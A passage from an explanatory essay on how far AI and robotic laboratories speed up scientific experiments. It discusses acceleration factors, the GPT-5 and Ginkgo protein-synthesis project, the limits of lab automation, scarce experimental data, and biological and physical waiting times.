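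The 44% figure is therefore unreliable, and so is the explanation about good and bad judges of AI suggestions. The study is not evidence that AI helps materials scientists or that it fails to help them. But articles and policy papers from late 2024 and early 2025 still contain its numbers, and a reader who sees the same figure in several of them may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

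### Nobody has counted the discoveries

Without that paper, the evidence about science as a whole consists of scientists' reports that AI saves them hours and publication records showing that its users write more papers. A count of validated discoveries would be much more informative, but what exists is mostly individual cases. Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but describes the evidence for the full research loop as still often anecdotal.

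AlphaFold's effect can be measured by counting new protein structures, which experimenters deposit in the Protein Data Bank. This is much closer to counting discoveries than counting papers is. According to Google DeepMind, the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Busy laboratories may have been more likely to adopt AlphaFold, however, so it may not have caused all of the difference. Most sciences have no comparable archive, and the Innovation Growth Lab warns that robust evidence of AI's impact on science as a whole is limited.

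A convincing study of other fields would do what Toner-Rodgers claimed to have done. Researchers would give AI to some laboratories before others, choosing them at random, and agree in advance on what counts as a confirmed discovery. They would also need outside scientists to check the results, since a laboratory can easily mistake a known compound for a new one, as the A-Lab's experience shows. In chemistry or biology such a study could take years, and by then the laboratories would be using much better AI than the study had tested.

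## How much do robotic laboratories speed up experiments?

Robotic laboratories allow a more direct measurement of speedup than surveys or paper counts. Researchers can give the same task to an algorithm and to another method, then count how many experiments each needs. But a robot can also finish each experiment sooner, which is easy to confuse with needing fewer experiments. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites claims of acceleration that range from twofold to a thousandfold.

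### How an algorithm chooses the next experiment

Nearly all the self-driving laboratories in their review use *Bayesian optimisation*, which chooses each experiment from a statistical model of the results so far. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature that gives the highest yield from a reaction. The laboratory fits the model to the yields it has measured and uses it to score the temperatures it hasn't tried. It then runs the reaction at the temperature with the highest score, adds the result to its data and repeats the process.

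The usual model, a *Gaussian process*, assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields. Suppose that before any experiments it predicts a yield of 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After one experiment with a yield of y, the model's prediction for another temperature is

predicted yield = 50 + r(y − 50)

uncertainty = 20√(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the yields at the two temperatures. If r is 0.61 for temperatures 20 °C apart and 0.14 for temperatures 40 °C apart, a result from 20 °C away changes the prediction a lot, while one from 40 °C away hardly changes it. The program combines several results in much the same way, accounting for how much their information overlaps.

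The program also needs a rule for scoring each temperature. A common one is

score = predicted yield + κ × uncertainty

where κ (kappa) sets how much weight to give to the unknown. Suppose the first two experiments gave yields of 40% at 60 °C and 60% at 100 °C. With κ = 1, three of the untested temperatures score as follows:

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
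| 80 °C | 50.0 | 11.9 | 61.9 |
| 120 °C | 56.9 | 15.8 | 72.7 |
| 140 °C | 51.6 | 19.8 | 71.4 |

The laboratory would try 120 °C next. With κ = 2 it would try 140 °C, where the predicted yield is lower but less certain. If the experiment at 120 °C gives a yield of 70%, the predicted yield at 140 °C rises to 62.5% and its score to 77.3, so the laboratory tries 140 °C next. Real searches usually vary several things at once, such as temperature, time and the proportions of the ingredients, but the calculation works the same way.

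### Six times fewer experiments than what?

The *acceleration factor* measures how many experiments an algorithm saves:

acceleration factor = n_reference / n_algorithm

The *acceleration factor* is the number of experiments the reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. If random choices take 120 experiments to reach a 90% yield and the algorithm takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6. The *enhancement factor* is the algorithm's best result divided by the reference method's best result after the same number of experiments. If the best yield after 20 experiments is 90% with the algorithm and 75% with random choices, the enhancement factor is 1.2.

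Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, of which only about 40% had compared their performance with another method. The median acceleration factor was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100. Enhancement factors for the measured property were mostly between 1 and 2. The best possible result limits the enhancement factor. For example, if a typical recipe yields 60% and the best possible one yields 90%, no algorithm can achieve a factor above 1.5.

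Of the 33 acceleration factors that the review lists, only 7 come from studies that ran physical experiments for the comparison. Another 19 come from replaying old data, and 7 from computer models. The factor also depends on the target chosen. For one robot that tested the toughness of small printed structures, it is 18 if the target is the best result from a grid of evenly spaced designs, but 56 if the target is the algorithm's own best result.

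The most common reference method is random choice, and a skilled chemist usually does better. Suppose random choice needs 120 experiments, a chemist needs 40, and the algorithm needs 20. The algorithm is then six times as efficient as random choice but only twice as efficient as the chemist.

Few studies have compared algorithms with people. In one, which used a simplified model with only the temperature to choose, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10, an acceleration factor of about 1.3. Another compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with many more settings, using yields that a laboratory had already measured. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, probably because the algorithm had no knowledge of chemistry to draw on. By the 15th experiment the algorithm had overtaken their average, and within 50 it had found the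 best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Expertise doesn't always help, though. The review also lists a battery study in which random choice was 1.3 times as efficient as a human.

Using fewer experiments doesn't always save time. Suppose an algorithm needs 20 experiments where random selection needs 120. Random experiments don't depend on one another, so a laboratory with 120 reactors could run them all in a day. If the algorithm waits for each day's result before choosing the next experiment, it takes 20 days. Some versions choose experiments in batches, which takes less time but bases each choice on less information.

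Researchers often don't count the experiments they did beforehand to set sensible limits and get the machine working. If there were 30 of these, the first search would need 50 experiments in total instead of 20, and the reduction from 120 would fall from sixfold to 2.4-fold. Later searches could reuse that work. Experiments are also only part of a project. In the 100-day project with 40 days of laboratory work, doing that work six times faster would cut the total to 66.7 days, making the project 1.5 times faster.

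The algorithm's advantage also changes during a search. Adesiji and colleagues found that enhancement factors usually peak after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting, then decline as random choice catches up. Acceleration factors tend to be higher with more settings, which is encouraging for materials research because a recipe can easily have half a dozen. But all these figures describe searches for the best point within limits people have set, and a better battery might need an ingredient outside those limits.

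### Faster experiments

Robots can also run more experiments in the same time. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for catalysts that use electricity to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Robots made the metal powders, and a parallel test rig measured 30 catalysts in two hours.

The search took 5 weeks, compared with 60 weeks by conventional methods, a figure that was estimated rather than measured in a second search. The twelvefold gain combines faster tests with better choices of what to test, which the chemists helped make. The software showed them curves of how each property of a catalyst affected its predictions, and they redrew some by hand to reflect what they knew about the reaction. Edward Sargent, who worked on the project, is also one of Huerta's coauthors.

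Scientific American reports that Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, or between three and four a second. In each experiment, robots treat and photograph cells in a tiny well. The cells still take their usual time to grow and respond, so a biologist who needs one experiment's result to plan the next gains much less than the weekly total suggests.

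The magazine also says that the A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory whose new compounds other chemists disputed, works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. In its original 17-day run, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day. A person working at a hundredth of that speed would try one every five days, which seems slow for a chemist with the same furnaces. The laboratory has improved since then, but a comparison like this depends heavily on the person's equipment.

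Getting results sooner may have a benefit that these numbers don't measure. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, says that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question, while those who get rapid answers stay engaged and ask different questions.

### Language models in charge of the robots

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses little chemical knowledge beyond the settings and limits that people give it. Language models are trained on much of the scientific literature, so they might make better first guesses and suggest ingredients that people hadn't listed.

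The largest test so far connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the test in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells. Most plates held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design. The robots then filled the wells, left them, usually for 20 hours, and measured how strongly they glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round.

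Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested about 30,000 mixtures by one count in the paper and 36,000 by another. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates in the paper's main count had serious design errors. GPT-5 also suggested several useful ingredients before it had access to the paper describing the previous record.

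People also contributed a great deal. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and bought many of the extra ingredients GPT-5 proposed. They also remade the best mixtures by hand in larger tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tubes. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid, the same recipe made about a tenth as much protein.

Producing 27% more protein would by itself lower the cost per gram by about 21%. The rest of the saving came from a cheaper mixture, mainly because it contained less DNA and less cell extract, the two most expensive ingredients. GPT-5 didn't choose how much of these to use, because the robots put a fixed amount of each into every well. It did find mixtures that made more protein with less DNA and extract, although Ginkgo's staff had also improved the extract.

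The biggest improvement came in the fourth round. Just before it, the staff changed the DNA and the extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper on the previous record. Because these changes came together, nobody can tell how much each one helped. The project also had no parallel search by chemists or by ordinary Bayesian optimisation, so we can't calculate an acceleration factor from it.

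The reactions themselves weren't the main delay. Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, but the project took six months. Even the last three rounds, which went much faster, took two months. Some of the remaining time went to filling and measuring plates, since robots can't handle a hundred at once, but preparation and repairs to the method probably took much of it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that improving the protocols and handling the chemicals required human oversight, and that the results cover only one protein and one system. One of the new mixtures produced detectable amounts of nine of the twelve other proteins the team tried.

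In a smaller project, machines did more of the physical work. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes using a two-armed robot to remove a red dye from waste water with an electric current. A language model planned the work, and Bayesian optimisation chose five settings, including the voltage and the acidity. Other programs read the screens of instruments that had no other connection, and the arms moved the electrodes and the acidity probe.

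The robot ran 15 rounds in about 45 hours. The share of light passing through the water rose from 82% to 99.7%, meaning 98.5% of the remaining dye had gone. More than half of this increase in light came in the last round. The share had stayed between 86% and 88% from the sixth round to the thirteenth, and reached 89% in the fourteenth. The search ended after the fifteenth round, so no later round repeated the result. The team describes a search space of over 200 million conditions, but most are nearly identical because the team counts 5.00 and 5.01 volts as different conditions.

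The team estimates that two researchers would have needed about 30 days to do this kind of search by hand, including repeat measurements that the robot didn't make. A fairer comparison would give people the same 15 rounds. At three hours a round, someone working nine-hour days would finish in five days, while the robot took just under two because it worked through the night. The team hasn't compared its optimiser with others.

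These laboratories have very different rhythms:

| Laboratory | Average pace | Wait for one result | Work that people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dye removal | One test every 3 hours | About 3 hours | Demonstrated the movements that the robot learned |
| Berkeley battery search | One sample every 3.6 hours | At least 21 hours | Sealed samples for the X-ray measurement |
| Carbon dioxide catalysts | One every 4 minutes during testing | 2 hours | Edited the model's predictions |
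| OpenAI and Ginkgo | One mixture every 9 minutes | Usually at least 20 hours | Prepared chemicals and improved the method |

An AI that proposes an experiment still has to turn it into exact instructions for the machines. AutoLabs, a set of language-model agents at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, does this for a robot called Big Kahuna. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the robot could fully carry out two of five test experiments. An expert's help improved the instructions a lot, but the expert still missed some errors, including an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. When people without that expertise answered the system's questions, the instructions were worse than if the system had made its own decisions.

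A language model might also ignore the results. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which researchers shuffled the experimental results before showing them to AI agents. The agents often chose the same next experiments anyway, so they must have relied on prior knowledge. Those agents used older models, but the test is a good one for any laboratory that says its AI learns from experiments.

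Hur and Lee plan to avoid this problem by passing all results through a statistical model, and to save time by replacing slow measurements with quick ones. For example, a quick hardness test gives a fair idea of how much pulling force a metal part can withstand. Their AI would order the slower strength test only when the prediction was too uncertain. This should work within one family of alloys, but a hardness test can't detect hidden pores that would make the part snap. Their paper is a proposal, and they have not yet tested it against ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

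### Why people still do most laboratory work

Mahajan (2026) argues in *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go* that cost is often the main obstacle to automating laboratory work. After talking to automation engineers, researchers and the heads of several robotics companies, Mahajan concluded that machines could already do most procedures in an ordinary biology laboratory, but that most laboratories don't repeat a procedure often enough to justify setting up a machine.

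Even moving liquids takes careful preparation. An engineer has to tell the machine the exact position and dimensions of every container, and how quickly to draw up and release each liquid. Water is easy, but a thick liquid like glycerol takes a lot of trial and error. Suppose the set-up takes 40 hours at $100 an hour. It then costs 40 cents per run if the laboratory runs the procedure 10,000 times, but $80 per run if there are only 50 runs, in which case a person can probably do the work for less. Researchers often change a procedure after seeing the first results, so many procedures never reach 50 runs.

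Some lab tasks are so unusual that nobody would think of building a machine for them. In *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, Carroll (2026) recalls cycling to a shop in the first year of a PhD to buy a fresh coconut. The experiment needed plant cells to regrow their walls, which coconut water helps them do. Nobody has identified all the substances responsible, and heavily processed coconut water doesn't work. Carroll also crossed plants, froze samples under high pressure and spent long hours at a microscope. Carroll writes that if robots had taken over the routine gene-copying, the time saved would have gone to the microscope.

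Coley lists sticky powders, thick liquids and ingredients that spoil easily as difficult materials in chemistry. Coley also calls today's best autonomous laboratories "fenced-in explorers" because they can only test ideas that suit their equipment. A molecule that takes a chemist months to make may need dozens of different operations, and a robot that can do all but one can't make it.

Glassware is hard for robots too. *Lab for AI and automation*, from the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium, says that robots have trouble seeing transparent objects and often can't adapt when something goes wrong. A robot can break a glass tube by gripping it too firmly or drop it by gripping too gently, so the dye-removal team designed several sets of fingertips that the robot can swap. Live animals are even harder to handle because they move. Mahajan's only experience of laboratory work ended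 when a struggling rat tore out its implant.

Small failures add up over a long procedure. If an experiment has 50 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete only about 60% of its experiments without an error. At 99.9%, it will complete about 95%. A person who drops a lid picks it up and carries on, but in many robotic laboratories a mistake like that stops everything. When a rack jams or a sample spills overnight at the A-Lab, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras.

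Experimenters also rely on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that they haven't written down. A chemist may recognise from a slight change of colour that a reaction has finished, or feel through the pipette that a liquid is thicker than it should be. An AI can't learn this from papers that don't record it. Chen, Lu and colleagues point out that most robotic laboratories don't gain this kind of skill with practice either, so their measurements don't improve with repetition.

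Practical laboratory skill greatly reduced the number of repeat experiments needed in the Ginkgo project. In the first round, GPT-5 flagged that copies of the same mixture gave results that varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff then tested the ingredients by hand, diluted some so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation fell to 17%. The number of repeats needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the square of the variation, so it fell more than fivefold, a reduction nearly as large as the median acceleration factor.

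Robots may also automate only a small part of the job. A laboratory manager who commented on Mahajan's essay thinks success in the laboratory is 80% preparation, 15% documentation and only 5% carrying out the experiment. The manager had started using an AI agent for protocols and notes, and reported getting two to three times as much done each week without any new robots. This is one person's impression after two weeks, but it suggests that software can speed up a laboratory where people do all the physical work.

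### Would general-purpose robots change the answer?

Many roboticists reply that these limits apply to machines built for one task. A general-purpose robot could use ordinary equipment, detect its own mistakes and learn a new procedure without weeks of engineering. Laboratories could also benefit from the better robot arms that factories and warehouses are already paying for.

In a modest version of this idea, which Mahajan thinks is quite close, the robot detects that a pipette tip is crooked or that it failed to pick up any liquid, and tries again. This could also make automation cheaper, because a robot that corrects its own errors doesn't need such precise parts. In an ambitious version, the robot watches a video of a graduate student doing an experiment and then does it too. In February 2026 Mahajan judged this to be far away, partly because laboratory work is so different from the household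 and warehouse tasks that most robots train on, but added that it might arrive sooner than anyone expects.

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) describes an AI system that works out which skills a laboratory lacks for a new experiment and then develops them. The system builds a computer model of the room from photographs and manuals, practises each movement in simulation, and tries it on the real robot once people have approved. For fine movements, such as fitting one part into another, the robot uses force sensing to correct errors too small for its cameras to detect.

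The team tested the system by making *quantum dots*, tiny crystals that glow in a colour that depends on their size. The robots completed 19 stages and filled 96 wells, which were then heated at 60 °C for eight hours. Researchers still set the goal and approved the plans. The experiment used mostly liquids, so it provides little evidence about how well the system would handle sticky powders or live animals.

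Carroll expects rare laboratory tasks to be automated only at about the time that robots can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing and car repair. Carroll gives no date, so the roboticists could agree and still expect both to happen soon. Carroll also admits that people who say AI can't do something have a poor record.

Laboratories could benefit well before then if setting up a robot becomes cheaper. If an AI cut Mahajan's 40 hours of engineering to one hour, the set-up cost for a procedure that runs 50 times would drop from $80 to $2 per run, and many everyday experiments would become worth automating. Bai and colleagues have shown that an AI can do this kind of work, but they haven't yet measured how much engineering time it saves.

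## Can laboratories and experimental data grow as fast as AI?

If experiments slow research, one answer is to build far more laboratories. Optimists expect AI to help, because capable researchers work on whatever slows them down. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a civilisation of outstanding scientists and workers whose minds run 10,000 times faster than ours. They would soon notice that they were mostly delayed by waiting for experimental results, and would work on shortening the wait.

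Setting up an experiment on a laboratory robot is "surprisingly slow", according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). PNNL researchers have already built an AI system, AutoLabs, to speed up this one step by writing the robot's instructions.

### What made DNA sequencing so cheap?

The supplement's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the work in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. Even if "most" means only half, the work went 5.5 times faster in those two years than in the previous eleven.

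The cost of sequencing one human genome kept falling, from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007, under $8,000 in early 2012 and about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. On average it halved every 14 months. The steepest fall came when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once.

Sequencing was unusually easy to improve in this way. All DNA uses the same four letters, so a machine that can read one genome can read any other. It can read many fragments at once, and reading the same stretch repeatedly exposes mistakes. Many laboratories also wanted the same measurement, which gave manufacturers reason to invest in it. X-ray diffraction has some of these advantages, but somebody has to make the powdered sample first, and each new compound needs its own recipe.

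The project's early finish also depended on what counted as finished. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't piece together, and researchers didn't fill those gaps until 2022. The cost of reading DNA also fell much faster than the cost of finding out what it does. The CRISPR-like system that Claude agents found illustrates this difference.

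### Who is building laboratories?

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led Google DeepMind's GNoME project, left to co-found Periodic Labs. In *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (Physics Today), he says that theory and simulation are not enough for solid-state physics, and that building a laboratory inside a big software company was proving difficult. Periodic raised $300 million in its first funding round (Maini, 2026, *Periodic Labs*), and its competitor Lila Sciences has raised $550.7 million in total.

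Google DeepMind has since decided to build a laboratory anyway, an automated materials laboratory in Britain to be set up in 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Governments are paying for laboratories too. In its July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind notes that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network, and that the federal Genesis Mission will open the national laboratories' facilities to universities and AI companies. Huerta and colleagues describe a shared robotic facility at Carnegie Mellon University.

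| Programme | What it is meant to do | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lila Sciences | Let AI run every stage of research in robotic "AI Science Factories" | Laboratories that have tested mRNA therapies and catalysts for making hydrogen |
| Periodic Labs | Find new superconductors with AI and robots | A powder laboratory that has supplied training data for one AI model |
| Google DeepMind | Make and measure hundreds of materials a day | A biology laboratory inside London's Francis Crick Institute |
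| Genesis Mission | Connect national laboratories with AI companies and universities | The national laboratories' existing instruments and data |
| National Science Foundation network | Let researchers program experiments at distant sites | $100 million in funding |
| Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry | Turn plain-language requests into robotic experiments | 60,000 square feet of laboratories with over 80 major instruments |

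The Genesis Mission relies heavily on equipment that the government already owns. AZoM's *SLAC'S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the contribution of one national laboratory, SLAC in California. Better access may get more out of such machines, but it doesn't add new ones. CuspAI's "AI Materials Foundry" is a coalition with Nvidia, Meta and more than 45 partners, not a factory as its name suggests, according to Dina's *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (2026). Google DeepMind's latest announcement is for a laboratory in the United States that will study robots, according to Europa Press' *Google DeepMind abrirá un nuevo laboratorio de robótica en EE.UU* (2026).

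Periodic shows how long it takes to get started. It was founded in May 2025. That October it had a laboratory, but the robots were not yet running, according to *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*. In September 2026 it released its first model, Neon, trained partly on data from its own laboratory. Neon interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, the step that caused the A-Lab so much trouble, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test that Periodic designed. This is useful progress, but interpreting X-ray patterns better is still a long way from discovering a new superconductor.

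Lila's results are broader. Huerta and colleagues, two of whom work at Lila, write that its system has produced better catalysts for making hydrogen and mRNA therapies that outperform existing commercial candidates. But *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says the best-funded companies have published little evidence that outsiders can examine.

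The roadmap also assesses the field against 14 goals the group had set a year earlier, such as common controls for instruments and experiments that span several institutions. None had been fully achieved. The group had made partial progress on six, rewritten one and left seven open, including a national framework for sharing instruments. Software standards advanced fastest, while robots and sample handling remained less flexible.

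Suppose Google DeepMind's new laboratory handles 300 samples a day. GNoME's list contains about 380,000 supposedly stable crystals, and the A-Lab tried about six recipes for each of its targets. If each crystal on the list also took six recipes, one laboratory would need about 21 years to work through them all, but 21 laboratories could do it in a year. Building that many is possible. Most attempts to make the crystals would probably fail, though, and chemists would still have to find out which of the new materials were useful.

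Money is also less of a limit than it may seem. Maini puts the world's spending on research and development at $2.9 trillion in 2024. Lila and Periodic have together raised about 0.03% of that. If spending on robotic laboratories started at $1 billion a year and doubled annually, it would take more than eleven years to reach $2.9 trillion. Robotic laboratories could therefore grow quickly for a long time by taking a share of existing budgets, if they give better results than the work they replace.

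### Why are good experimental data so scarce?

Liam Fedus, Periodic's other co-founder, helped create ChatGPT. In 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese-language account of an interview, Fedus recalls that soon after the company set up its small laboratory, the scientists said they couldn't make sense of all the data and needed help. He says in Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* that a single experiment can produce gigabytes. AI software can be useful in a laboratory that produces more data than its scientists can interpret.

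Published data are harder to use. Two groups can do the same experiment and get different results, and papers on synthesising a material leave out many details of the method. Maini gives the example of *formation enthalpy*, the energy needed to assemble atoms into a particular structure. Published values are so noisy that a model trained on them can't predict the value for the next compound accurately enough to be useful.

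Papers also rarely report failures, which can make a bad recipe look like a good one. Suppose chemists have tried to make a group of similar compounds 800 times at 600 °C, with a success rate of 10%, and 100 times at 800 °C, with a success rate of 60%. If they publish only their successes, the literature contains 80 recipes at 600 °C and 60 at 800 °C. A model trained on those papers would probably recommend 600 °C, although the higher temperature works six times as often. A robotic laboratory can avoid this problem by recording every attempt, including failures, which made up about 70% of the A-Lab's recipes.

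The records need context as well as numbers. Fedus says that an old set of simulation results is almost useless if nobody knows what question it was meant to answer or whether the answer was yes or no. To capture this context, Periodic first asked its scientists to wear cameras in the laboratory. They didn't much like it, so the company switched to voice recordings and uploaded notebooks. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues add that some instruments now produce data too fast to store, so software discards part of it. If the software doesn't record what it removed and why, nobody can check that decision later.

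Deliberately collecting data can be cheap if the equipment already exists. In June 2025 the British government committed up to £8 million to OpenBind, a project to measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. It aims to collect 20 times as much of this data as researchers had gathered in the previous 50 years. The budget can be small because OpenBind uses an existing synchrotron, Diamond Light Source near Oxford, and because the samples are similar enough for one standard procedure. The Human Genome Project, which had to develop much of its technology along the way, cost $2.7 billion.

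Who owns the data also matters, because companies have good reasons to keep theirs private. Maini describes Periodic's unpublished failures as a possible lasting advantage over its competitors. Other laboratories may have to repeat the same failed experiments because they can't see the results. Google DeepMind argues that AI agents strengthen the case for funding new open datasets, and suggests that agents might help choose which ones to collect.

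### Can an AI learn laboratory work without doing it?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI can't become good at most things without practising them in the real world. Reed is writing about AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre, but the argument also applies to laboratories.

Language models learn mostly from text, and for most kinds of work the text only describes what people did. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work. Reed compares training AI on descriptions to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. The methods section of a chemistry paper is like that commentary, since it leaves out the chemist's tacit knowledge. Even if an AI learned a thousand times more from each example, it would gain nothing without examples to learn from.

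Reed doubts that simulated practice can fill the gap, because an AI that has never done a task can't tell whether what counts as success in the simulation would also count in the real world. Reed notes that even in programming, where tests are easy to run, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark.

The usual reply is that robots already learn a good deal in simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI systems have sometimes learned to control robots entirely in simulation. Bai and colleagues' robots also practised in simulation before making quantum dots. Simulation works best for movements, because programmers can simulate a rigid arm and a rack of tubes quite accurately. It is less promising for a sticky powder, whose behaviour can change with the humidity.

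Skills can also carry over from one task to another, so a robot that has learned to pour one liquid should need less practice with the next. Nobody knows how much carries over in materials science. Periodic's founders say it is an open question how well a model trained on superconductors would do on magnets, let alone on fluid mechanics. In chemistry, what Microsoft's Skala learned from molecules carried over well to ice but less reliably to other crystals.

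Reed also considers an AI that knows little about the world but learns extremely fast once it starts working in it. Reed objects that its developers couldn't tell which way of learning was best without testing it on varied real problems. That seems right, but a company would need only a good sample of such problems, and Lila, Periodic and Google DeepMind now have laboratories that can supply some.

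Reed also argues that some market information, such as what customers will pay for, doesn't exist until people make their choices. This could slow down a company trying to sell a new battery, but it doesn't affect how well a powder conducts ions.

So Reed is probably right that AI will need real practice to become good at laboratory work, but it needn't take as long as a person does. If 1,000 robots practise for a week, they accumulate about 19 years of experience. They can then share what they learned by copying software, whereas each graduate student has to develop a feel for sticky powders from scratch. The main cost would be building 1,000 robots and supplying them with materials.

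### How fast could laboratories multiply?

The computing power available for AI is growing far faster than most of the physical equipment that scientists use. The table compares Genewein and colleagues' estimate of this growth, which includes improvements in software, with the fall in sequencing costs, the growth of the Protein Data Bank, and the International Federation of Robotics' count of industrial robots.

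| What is growing | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Effective computing power for AI | About tenfold a year | Under 4 months |
| DNA sequenced per dollar | About 180,000-fold from 2001 to 2022 | 14 months |
| Industrial robots in use | 9% in 2024 | 8 years |
| Measured protein structures | From 100,000 in 2014 to 200,000 in early 2023 | Nearly 9 years |

If AI's effective computing power kept growing tenfold a year for five years, it would increase 100,000-fold, while the number of robots, growing at its current rate, would increase by about half. Laboratories are harder to count, but Periodic trained a model on its own experiments 16 months after it was founded. Effective computing power would grow about twentyfold in that time.

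These rates don't show how fast robot production could grow if demand rose sharply, because factories currently make only as many robots as customers want, and few of those customers are laboratories. Experimental capacity can also grow much faster than the number of machines, as it did in DNA sequencing, where each new generation of sequencers read far more DNA than the last.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought estimate how fast industry could grow if AI directed it. They think AI could at first raise physical output tenfold within a few years by telling human workers what to do. They estimate that when robots can do all the physical work, the robots and their factories could double about once a year using today's manufacturing technology, and faster as the technology improves.

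If laboratories doubled every year too, there would be 32 times as many after five years and about 1,000 times as many after ten. They would still fall far behind computing power, but chemists could test many more candidates. The estimate depends on robots that can replace people throughout the supply chain, from mining metals to repairing other robots. Today's robots are a long way from that, as they still have trouble handling glassware and sticky powders. Laboratories also need specialised instruments and very pure chemicals, and a shortage of either could slow construction even if robots were plentiful.

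The stage in which AI directs people is much closer, and it could increase experimental capacity before anyone builds another laboratory. An instrument that researchers use for 40 hours a week is idle for the other 128. Running it day and night would give them about four times as many measurements, if they had enough samples and a person or robot to load them. This would help less at synchrotrons, which already run overnight and where many scientists struggle to get time.

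## Which delays would remain with better AI and more robots?

Even a laboratory full of capable robots would spend much of its time waiting. Mice have to grow up, metal has to corrode, and patients have to take a drug for months before anyone knows whether it works. More equipment shortens some of these waits by letting the lab run many experiments at once, and quicker substitute tests shorten others, but neither helps with a few of them.

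| What researchers wait for | Typical time | Would more equipment help? | Is there a quicker substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated battery recipes, heated one at a time for 21 hours each | 88 days | Yes, 100 furnaces would take 21 hours | Sometimes |
| Concrete reaching its standard test strength | 28 days | No | Yes, warming it gives an estimate |
| Wear of an artificial hip | 10 years or more | No | Yes, a machine that "walks" day and night |
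| Corrosion of outdoor steel | Years to decades | No | Yes, but often unreliable |
| Nerve cells grown from a patient's cells, then aged | 5 to 6 months | No | Sometimes |
| One generation of mice | About 10 weeks | No | Rarely |
| A mouse reaching old age | About 2 years | No | Partly, since some strains age faster |
| The decay of a single proton | Over 10^34 years, if it ever happens | Yes, by watching more protons | No |
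| A supernova in our galaxy | One to three a century | No | No |

To study ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling muscles, researchers can grow these neurons from a patient's cells. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's Co-Scientist, says this takes about three months and ageing the neurons takes another 8 to 12 weeks. A robot could look after a thousand dishes at once, but each would still take that long.

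Researchers can sometimes save time by choosing different materials. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay points out that Robin, the AI system that looked for a treatment for blindness, had proposed testing drugs on fresh human eye cells. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line, which was faster and easier to get. Results from that cell line may not hold for fresh cells.

Building larger detectors can shorten the wait for some rare events in physics, but not for others. Some theories predict that protons eventually decay, though nobody has seen it happen. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors about 7.5 × 10^33 protons in a tank of water. If protons lasted 10^34 years on average, about three of them would decay every four years, and a tank twice as large would contain twice as many decays. But a larger detector can't increase the number of supernovae in our galaxy. Telescopes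 find thousands of supernovae a year in other galaxies, but today's neutrino detectors pick up only the nearest ones. The last supernova detected through its neutrinos was in 1987, and it gave physicists about two dozen neutrinos to study.

### A thousand experiments at once, or ten in a row

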